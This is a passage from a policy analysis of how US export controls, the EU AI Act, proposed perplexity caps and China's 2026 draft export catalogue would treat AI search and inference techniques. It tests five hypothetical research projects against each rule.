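The other five are neural networks, computer vision, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies and AI chips. Some items outside the AI category are just as broad. "Modeling and simulation" would include the Monte Carlo method, and "automated analysis algorithms" could describe almost any program that processes data.

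Some items on the list are techniques, such as genetic algorithms, and others are tasks, such as planning. A control on planning would be harder to get around than one on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), but it would also cover other planning software, such as programs that schedule trains.

Several of the items were also decades old. BIS asked commenters what stage of development should make a technology a candidate for control.

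BIS wanted to find "specific emerging technologies" within each category, not to control everything on the list. Before choosing a technology, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. All three factors would weigh against controlling general search algorithms. Foreign researchers already have them, American companies in many industries depend on them, and a license requirement would do little to limit the spread of methods already published in textbooks.

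If BIS had listed a technology as emerging, it would have had to require a license to send that technology to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. BIS initially gave the public 30 days to comment, then extended the period in December.

### One kind of mapping software

The control on AI software that followed, in January 2020, was much narrower than any item on the list. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common design for recognizing images, to analyze satellite pictures and similar data. The software must do all of the following:

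1. It gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. It adjusts the scale, color and rotation of the positive examples so that they differ less from one another.
3. It trains the network on the examples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

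Exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada, and the only exception was for certain shipments by or for the US government.

The 2018 notice described this field as "computer vision (e.g., object recognition, image understanding)". The 2020 wording leaves out nearly all of it, including face recognition, medical scans and self-driving cars. An engineer can check each condition against the software without guessing what anyone will use it for. The weakness is that the wording covers only software that meets every condition, so a program that did the same job from typed commands would fail the first, and one that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network would fail the third.

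BIS put the software in a temporary category it had created in 2012 for items that don't fit an existing entry. A listing there lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed a matching control to an international group. The United States proposed one to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss it in 2021. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control to January 6, 2023. Any further extension needed a finding by a senior official and a published notice. In June 2026 BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still showed the 2023 date and no later amendment, so the control appears to have lapsed.

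A control on search could follow the same pattern. It might cover software specially designed to improve the answers of a general-purpose language model, if the software generates several partial solutions, scores them with a trained verifier, discards the weakest and extends the rest. It would not cover timetabling programs, the chemists' planner in Project B, best-of-N sampling or *PRISM*, which has no specially trained verifier.

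### Required, published and fundamental

Export law covers know-how as well as products, and it uses three concepts to separate controlled know-how from general knowledge. The first is "required" technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the 2018 act defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, while BIS's regulations use the word "required". The regulations limit required technology to the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance level or function.

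Suppose, for example, that the list controlled any language model system that solves at least 80% of a fixed set of problems. A laboratory's search system solves 70% with the UCT formula and a standard scorer, and 85% after the laboratory finds a better way to train the scorer. The UCT formula is necessary in the ordinary sense, since the system can't run without it. But only the new training method takes the system past 80%, so only that method is required technology.

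This test needs a performance level or a function to measure against, and the 2018 items had no performance levels. If BIS had simply listed "planning", the entry would not have separated the part of a planning program that matters for national security from the part found in every textbook.

The other two concepts are exclusions. The regulations do not cover published information if anyone may obtain it and pass it on, for example from a journal, a library or a public website. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The regulations also do not cover know-how from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. In the 2018 notice, BIS wrote that it did not want to extend its authority over fundamental research.

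University researchers writing a paper on a better selection rule for MCTS could share drafts with colleagues in any country under the exclusion for fundamental research. Once they post the paper, the exclusion for published information covers it. If a company pays for the work and can forbid publication, the researchers lose the exclusion for fundamental research, and the regulations apply to their drafts.

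An unpublished search system inside a frontier laboratory gets neither exclusion. It falls into EAR99, the residual class for software that is subject to the regulations but matches no entry on the control list. Exporters can send EAR99 software to most countries without a license. A "planning" entry would have moved the system out of that class, and the laboratory would then have needed a license to send the code to an office in China. It would generally also have needed one to show the code to a Chinese citizen on its staff in California, unless that person was a permanent resident, because American law treats such a disclosure as an export to China.

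The laboratory could still have developed the system, because export controls limit who may receive know-how but leave the research lawful for everyone already allowed to see it.

### From techniques to weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that instead targeted model weights. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That threshold is a hundred times the training cap in MIRI's draft agreement. Companies needed a license to export these weights to any destination unless an exception applied, and BIS would normally refuse one except for 18 partners, including Canada, Japan and Taiwan.

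The control did not apply to published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, weights can't be meaningfully controlled after publication, and First Amendment protection for code is another obstacle to controlling them. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out later restrictions.

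This entry was much easier to apply than "planning" would have been, because a file of weights is a definite object and its developer knows roughly how much computation produced it. It could not affect a railway planner or a chess programmer, but it also hardly affected search. The guidelines for approved data centers abroad in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allowed customers to use a model through an interface or rent chips for inference. BIS would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. A foreign customer could therefore have drawn 10,000 samples per problem from a controlled model as long as the weights stayed where they were.

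The guidelines also let approved operators fine-tune a controlled model using no more than 25% of the operations it took to train. For a model at the threshold, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, at least 250 times what the first round of search in rStar-Math could have used. An operator that lawfully held the weights could have run much of the cycle in Project E, because generating solutions would have counted as inference and training on them as fine-tuning.

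One provision required operators to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high level of security as weights. Like the November 2025 version of MIRI's Article VIII, it referred to training but not inference.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed the entry for weights.

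The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS wrote the rule to cover computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so chips that a Chinese company rents for tree search count toward the same limit as chips rented for training. The rule does not address better search algorithms, which would let that company get more from the same chips.

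### Two models by name

Between those two rules, the department tried a more direct restriction on two Anthropic models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. Researchers then reportedly found a way around the safeguards that gave users the model's full ability to find security flaws and write working attacks. On June 12 the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model.

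HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide. On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

The letter rested partly on the same section of the 2018 act as the list of techniques. Mayer Brown describes three ways in which it broke new ground:

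- It treated a model as controlled technology without identifying any item that the model was required to develop, produce or use.
- It treated use over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not one. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS that power.
- It applied to every foreign person, although its other legal basis, a rule on military intelligence, is tied to particular countries such as China and Russia.

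A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

When a restriction names a model, people who lose access to it can't run any search over it, because they can no longer draw samples. They would still be free to use the same search program on any other model. The episode also resembles what might happen if someone found a search method that drew a dangerous ability out of an existing model. In both cases the weights stay the same and the discovery is about how to use them. In June the department restricted the models but not the method of bypassing their safeguards. It could do so quickly because one company held the weights. If the models had been open-weight, nobody who received the letter could have shut them off.

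The November 2026 rule left the control list without an entry written for model weights. The main arrangement for new models is a voluntary review under an executive order of June 2, which lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement, but HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary when BIS can respond to a release with another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, using the temporary category that once held the mapping software.

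A permanent licensing system for weights might also face the objections that the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Bernstein*. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any such system.

### The five test projects

The table shows how the projects would fare under the 2018 items, if BIS had adopted them word for word, and under the January 2025 control on weights.

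| Project | 2018 items | 2025 weights control |
|---|---|---|
| A: theorem about tree search | Matches "planning", but exempt as fundamental research | Not covered: no weights |
| B: planner for chemists | Covered if the team keeps it private | Not covered: network far too small |
| C: search library | Matches "planning", but exempt once published | Not covered: no weights |
| D: process reward model | Matches "natural language processing", but exempt once published | Not covered: too small, and published |
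| E: training on search results | Covered when the laboratory shares its methods with foreign persons | Covers the new model's weights if they are closed and above the threshold |

Under the 2018 wording, the need for a license depends more on whether the technology is secret than on its link to advanced AI. If a drug company kept the planner in **Project B** secret, it would need a license to share the code with a laboratory in Shanghai. The group in **Project D** would not need a license to post its scorer publicly, even though anyone could then attach it to a frontier model.

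The public library in **Project C** is exempt, but if a company added an unpublished selection rule to its own copy, the exemption would not cover that rule. The rule would come under the "planning" entry even if the company used it only for school timetables.

Neither wording would stop **Project E**. A laboratory in the United States could search over its current model, train the next one on the results and sell access to it at home, as long as it kept the controlled code or weights from foreign persons who lacked a license. The weights control might not apply even to exports. If the laboratory trained the new model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would be below the threshold. The laboratory could send the weights and the search program abroad together, and the buyer could use heavy search to get answers as good as those of a larger model that the control covered.

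## The EU AI Act and other rules that measure training

The US government set a training-compute threshold in its January 2025 control on model weights but never enforced the control. The European Union has a similar threshold in force. Its AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products sold or used in the EU, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act does not cover most research, but its drafters had to separate AI from ordinary software and decide which computation counts as training, as anyone drafting a research restriction would have to do.

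### A chess program and the definition of AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Because that could describe a great deal of software, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe several kinds of program that fall outside the definition. One is "classical heuristics", with a chess program that uses minimax as the example. The example appears in both the February 2025 draft, as Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) shows, and the final text of July.

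A minimax program looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies leading to scores of +3 and −5, and another allows replies leading to +1 and 0. The program plays the second move because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −5 for the first. In a classical chess program, people wrote the formula, for example by giving a queen nine points and a pawn one.

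The Commission excludes such a program because it applies predefined rules and can assess a position "without requiring prior learning from data". The Commission adds that heuristic methods may adapt and generalize less well than systems that learn from experience.

This reasoning fits poorly with the rest of the guidelines. An earlier paragraph lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a program an AI system. It also counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they too ran on rules written by people. The Commission treats the ability to adapt after release as optional, so that can't be what separates AI systems from the programs it excludes. The guidelines' only other explanation is that some programs infer "in a narrow manner" and have a limited capacity to analyze patterns, which is a matter of degree.

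Programs that combine classical search with a learned model are harder to classify. The chess program Stockfish scored positions with a handwritten formula until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network trained to score them. Its search remained a refined form of minimax, but the Commission's reason for the exclusion no longer applies because the program now depends on learning from data.

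The Commission also excludes machine learning that only speeds up established optimization methods, including by supplying "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". A railway planner that used a small network to choose the next branch in branch and bound would probably be excluded. Stockfish fits less well, because the exclusion is for models that maintain performance while saving computation, and its network made it play better.

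Tree search over a language model is easier to classify. The language model, which proposes the steps, learned from data, and the guidelines give GPT technology as an example of AI that generates content. The whole therefore counts as an AI system, even if its search algorithm is old. In practice the test depends on the learned component and what it does, so it is a rule worded by object.

The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission writes that no automatic or exhaustive list is possible. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a doubtful case. This vagueness does little harm under the Act because, as the Commission points out, the Act sets no requirements for the vast majority of AI systems. Misclassifying a chess program therefore rarely matters, but the same mistake could stop somebody's work under a research ban that used the same definition.

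### Which computation counts

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is ten times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

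A developer can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The Commission may consider benchmark results and the tools a model can use, among other things. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the compute total covers work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models follow the same approach. The total therefore includes some inference, because models generate synthetic training data through inference.

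Suppose a laboratory uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model. Its current model, which has 100 billion parameters, had already generated 10 trillion tokens while searching for solutions to train on. At two operations per parameter per token, the search took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. If the laboratory had run the same search for customers and trained on none of the results, the total would have been 9 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply.

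The recital does not mention solutions that the verifier rejects. Its wording favors counting them, since a laboratory can't find the good solutions without generating the bad ones. In best-of-N on hard problems, counting them could make a large difference, because rejected samples may outnumber accepted ones many times over.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law doesn't list data generation, so a laboratory there could argue that the search in Project E doesn't count toward the total.

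Search that runs after release also falls outside the EU's rule on modified models. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A company that puts a tree-search program around a model does no training, so it can't reach that limit, whatever the effect on capability.

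### Research and the Act's exemptions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

These exemptions cover far more than the American one for fundamental research, which depends on an intention to publish. The second exemption covers a company that develops a secret search method in Europe, as long as the product isn't on the market. The developer of a very large model still has some early duties, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, and it may know this before training ends.

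In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone many duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software. The proposal did not change the 10²⁵ threshold.

### Can search take a model past the threshold?

When the EU and other governments wrote these rules, they assumed that more capable models would come mainly from larger training runs. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this was becoming less true as companies turned to reasoning at inference. Ruiloba Portilla summarizes two reasons that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the same year for why this change could undermine training-compute thresholds. A developer could use more computation for inference after release and get the abilities of a larger model. Or it could repeat the cycle in Project E, using heavy inference to produce training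 data for a better model of similar size.

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that a developer could keep training below the EU Act's threshold, add computation at inference, and reach frontier capability without the stricter scrutiny. It also argues that safety tests go out of date, because tests that give a model a fixed amount of computation at inference may miss abilities that appear when a user allows much more.

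*Position* (Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, calls improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains". Inference gains come from using more computation when a model runs. Systems gains come from what people build around the model, such as tools and programs that coordinate several copies of it. Asset gains come from something the developer didn't have, such as classified data. Best-of-N with a larger N is an inference gain, while a better verifier or a new tree-search program is closer to a systems gain.

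Goemans and colleagues cite recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines several of its own answers into better ones. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Qwen's developers reported training the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that comes to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because small Qwen3 models also learned from the outputs of larger ones.

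In another of their examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues worry most about the implications for open-weight models. If search makes these models as capable as closed ones, people who want to misuse AI can avoid the companies that could have cut off their access. A method for building a system around a model also spreads freely once somebody publishes it.

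They want to add to rules on models rather than replace them. For example, a developer might estimate what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, since the absolute limit of what it can do is hard to find.

### How much of the threshold survives

In his reply, Ruiloba Portilla compared published benchmark scores with the number of tokens each model used and with estimates of its training computation. He wrote the reply as a fellow at MIRI, and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. In every period he examined, scores rose with more tokens but then leveled off. At any given token budget, models with more training computation scored higher.

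He also estimated how much inference it takes to replace training. To score 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of about 14. The ratio of inference compute may be smaller still, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and need fewer operations per token.

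In these figures, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's computation matched models at the threshold, as Ord feared. But the larger models could use 1.6 million tokens too, which would put them ahead again. Training computation remains a good guide for a regulator that wants to identify the most capable models, but one that wants to keep every model below a fixed level of danger needs to know how much inference people will use.

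The EU's purpose is closer to the first. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent a particular danger, and search is a greater problem for it. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to one trained with 10²⁷, but he recommends allowing for some gain when setting the threshold.

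His analysis leaves repeated sampling and filtering, and therefore best-of-N, for later work. In his data, gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about nine times as much computation as gpt-oss-20b, beat the smaller model on every benchmark at every token budget. In *PRISM*, the smaller model with search outperformed the larger one without it. The two results are compatible, but they show how much a fixed training threshold can miss when only one developer uses search.

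The gains also vary by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well an agent helps customers. Snell and colleagues also found that the benefit of search varies, and that it makes up for a smaller model best on easier questions.

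The leveling-off may not last. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of computation per task used in their training from newer ones that keep improving well beyond it. Tillman expects teams of agents and better management of long contexts to extend this improvement. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, roughly 80,000 times the 1.6 million in the GPQA comparison. The result is evidence of how far a frontier model can go with inference, but not of how well inference replaces training, because nobody has shown that a much smaller model could do the same with more agents.

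Ruiloba Portilla takes Ord's other argument, about training data, more seriously. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data because smaller models are cheaper to run, and the cost of reaching a given score on one index has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Public data can't show whether laboratories have closed the loop that Ord describes, but the conditions for it are in place. The EU's method of counting partly addresses this, because it includes the operations used to generate data. But laboratories will have fewer operations to count as smaller models become able to produce equally good data with less computation.

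Training-compute thresholds still help regulators find the few developers at the frontier, but they are a weak guide to what a particular model can do, especially on tasks with a reliable verifier. *The Inference Gap* proposes testing a model at several inference budgets, which would provide some of the missing information. The EU could use the results to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk without changing the law.

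### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, could be a common metric for safety standards. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

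perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

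Under the proposal, laboratories would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a concrete milestone showing that they were better able to understand and monitor AI behavior. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI can become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

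Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning explains much of the capability gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he thinks the extra reinforcement learning that a loss limit would encourage may be more dangerous than pretraining. He also noted that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable.

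OpenAI's record supports the main objection. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Ivanov tried to measure the effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If the same held for closed models, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would hold for them, especially if a cap pushed laboratories to put all their effort into other methods.

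A laboratory could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives zero probability to any token containing one. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that laboratories would keep finding better algorithms while the cap was in force and then use them all at once. They still think a cap would be better than nothing, and would prefer to add limits on algorithmic research.

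Inference-time search such as best-of-N has no effect on perplexity, however many samples it draws. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a base model assigns to each token of a fixed text, so the model generates nothing and a verifier has nothing to choose from. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity either, for the same reason.

A capability index can register search, but only the search that testers run.

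| Measure | Search that a customer runs | Search that produces training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, as the EU counts it | Not counted | Counted |
| Perplexity | No effect | Registers only if the next base model predicts text better |
| Capability index | Registers if testers use the same search | Registers if the next model scores higher |

Like Dean and Larsen, Westover and Sheffield would instead limit the computation that companies use for work that improves AI (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). They accept that their definition will include some harmless work because they think missing work that speeds up AI would be much worse. They also treat work that needs little computation as negligible, which would leave out much of the research on search, such as Iyengar's measurements.

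### The five test projects

| Project | Definition of an AI system | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| A: theorem about tree search | Probably outside: classical search with no learning | Don't apply: no model |
| B: planner for chemists | Probably inside: a trained network guides it | Don't apply: the network does one task |
| C: search library | Depends on what the user connects | Don't apply: no model |
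| D: process reward model | Inside once it is part of a system | Probably don't apply: the scorer does one task |
| E: training on search results | Inside | Apply to the new model, and the search counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP |

The research exemptions would protect **Project A** even if its test program counted as an AI system. The exemption for purely scientific systems could cover **Project B** as long as the chemists used it only for research. If they sold it to drug companies, they would still have few duties under the Act, because planning a synthesis is not in itself a high-risk use.

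**Project C**'s code could be part of an AI system for one user and ordinary software for another. The timetable program, which uses a hand-coded count of clashes to score timetables, resembles the chess example. If a user connects the code to a language model, the combination is an AI system. The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules, so the programmers would seldom have to decide whether their code counts as part of an AI system.

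The scorer in **Project D** began as a general-purpose model, but fine-tuning it on a few hundred thousand solutions would take far less than a third of the original computation. The research group would therefore not take on a developer's duties for the original model. If a frontier laboratory later used the scorer to guide a search, the effect would not show up in the computation counted toward the 10²⁵ threshold unless the laboratory trained on the results.

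**Project E** is lawful under the Act whatever its size. If its total compute passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the laboratory would have to notify the Commission and manage the new model's risks, but it could continue the search and training, and keep researching how to improve both.

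## China's 2026 draft export catalogue

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed using thresholds like the EU's to decide which AI know-how may leave the country. The draft would restrict exports of technology for the largest models and the most elaborate agents (programs in which a model uses tools and works through a task largely by itself). Research inside China would remain unrestricted, and foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet.

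China's commerce and science ministries issued the draft on October 16 as Announcement No. 48. According to the text in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), they plan to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a license. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine.

### From the 2020 entries to the new draft

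The commerce ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an executive order against the video app TikTok, it added some AI technologies to the restricted list. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists two of them as "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" and "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". The second could describe the software that picks the next video for a TikTok user. Neither title includes a performance level, so the first could describe any chatbot, even a very simple one.

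A December 2022 draft narrowed the first entry to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages. The ministries issued the revised catalogue a year later, cutting the number of items from 164 to 134, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023).

The 2026 draft covers much more of AI, but its wording is more exact. In the ministry's explanation, which Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) prints in full, a spokesperson said that most of the new items have specific technical thresholds and that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a short film with notes, sets out several entries from the draft's annex. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains how some of them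 fit together. The main entries on models, agents and clusters are:

| Technology | Threshold | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | None | Prohibited |
| The same, trained on "important data" | None | Restricted |
| The largest or most capable models | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking | Restricted |
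| Advanced agents | 20-step task decomposition, 60 agents at once, 200 tools | Restricted |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | A high level of performance | Prohibited |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator chips | Restricted |

Core data and important data are the two most sensitive classes in China's data-security rules. The draft catalogue covers any model trained on either, regardless of the model's size.

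The two entries on agents combine three of the five ways to word a rule. They name an object (agents), set a scale, and make the strictness of the control depend on purpose. As Yuyuan Tantian explains, an agent technology that would ordinarily need a license may not be exported at all if its developers made it specially or mainly for a highly sensitive use.

Two further entries on computer security would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding vulnerabilities. Such methods often use generate-and-test, as in fuzzing, so this is one place where the draft could cover a search program because of what it searches for.

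### Three thresholds for models

Entry 266504X covers large models that pass any one of three thresholds. The first, 10²⁶ operations, is also the threshold in the American control on model weights, which the Commerce Department never enforced.

The second can catch a model that is far below the first. At six operations per parameter per token, a model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters every time would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If a model with 2 trillion parameters uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the total is

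6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a license because of its parameter count.

The third threshold is a capability that "reaches a globally leading level". Token Runner reports that a note in the annex defines this as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model could therefore need a license in March but not in September if enough better models came out in between. Exporters would also need to know which evaluations count, because a model may rank eighth in mathematics and thirtieth in programming.

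Search adds no training and no parameters, so it can't move a model past either of the first two thresholds, but it could move one past the third. If an evaluation ranked models together with their search programs, a method like *PRISM* could bring a small model into the top ten, and the developer would then need a license to send that model abroad. A developer who wanted to avoid this could submit results from single attempts and leave the search to the buyer.

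How much search research the entry would cover depends on which methods count as part of a large model's technology. In its explanation, the ministry discusses sending whole models abroad, but not the methods for running them. If the entry also covers know-how for getting better answers from these models, a company in Shanghai would need a license to send a foreign partner a private tree-search method built for a 3-trillion-parameter model. The company would not need a license if the same method were built for a 30-billion-parameter model, unless that model was in the top ten.

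A restriction of this kind would be narrower than the "planning" item on the American list of 2018, which would also cover train timetables. But it is weak against a method that works with models of any size. The company could develop its tree search on the small model, export the search freely, and let the partner attach it to a large one. An official could object that the company had always meant the search for the large model, but the company's purpose is harder to establish than a parameter count.

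### Counting an agent's steps

The draft's entry on advanced agents, 266505X, sets thresholds of at least 20 steps of task decomposition, at least 60 agents working at once and at least 200 tools, such as a web browser or a calculator. Task decomposition means dividing a job into smaller tasks. For example, an agent asked to build a website might split the work into designing the pages, writing the code and testing it.

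Token Runner lists the three numbers without specifying whether an agent technology must reach all of them. If it must, the entry covers only big teams of agents with many tools. If any one is enough, the entry covers a single agent that can plan 20 steps ahead, as many ordinary programming agents can.

Some of these numbers are also easy to change after export. The number of agents is often a setting, like N in best-of-N sampling, so a developer could ship a program limited to 59 agents and the buyer could raise the limit. A regulator could instead count how many agents the program can support, but a loop that runs 59 copies of an agent can usually run 60.

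Search makes the counting harder. A best-of-N program that draws 100 samples at once may use as much computing power as a team of 100 agents, but the samples don't divide up a task or exchange messages. In a tree search over mathematical reasoning, a solution may have 30 steps, but they form one argument rather than separate jobs. AlphaProof comes closer to dividing up a task, since it splits some goals into parts that each need a proof. The group of agents that solved Navier–Stokes is an easier case because it was far above the limit of 60.

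The ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops and remove items that are no longer advanced. This would help keep old methods out of the controls if officials act quickly enough. Otherwise, a fixed threshold of 60 agents could come to cover routine business software.

### Public technology and services

The draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain "through open source, published academic papers or other means." This exemption covers best-of-N sampling, the UCT formula and every published training recipe for a process reward model, even when a company uses them with a model above the thresholds.

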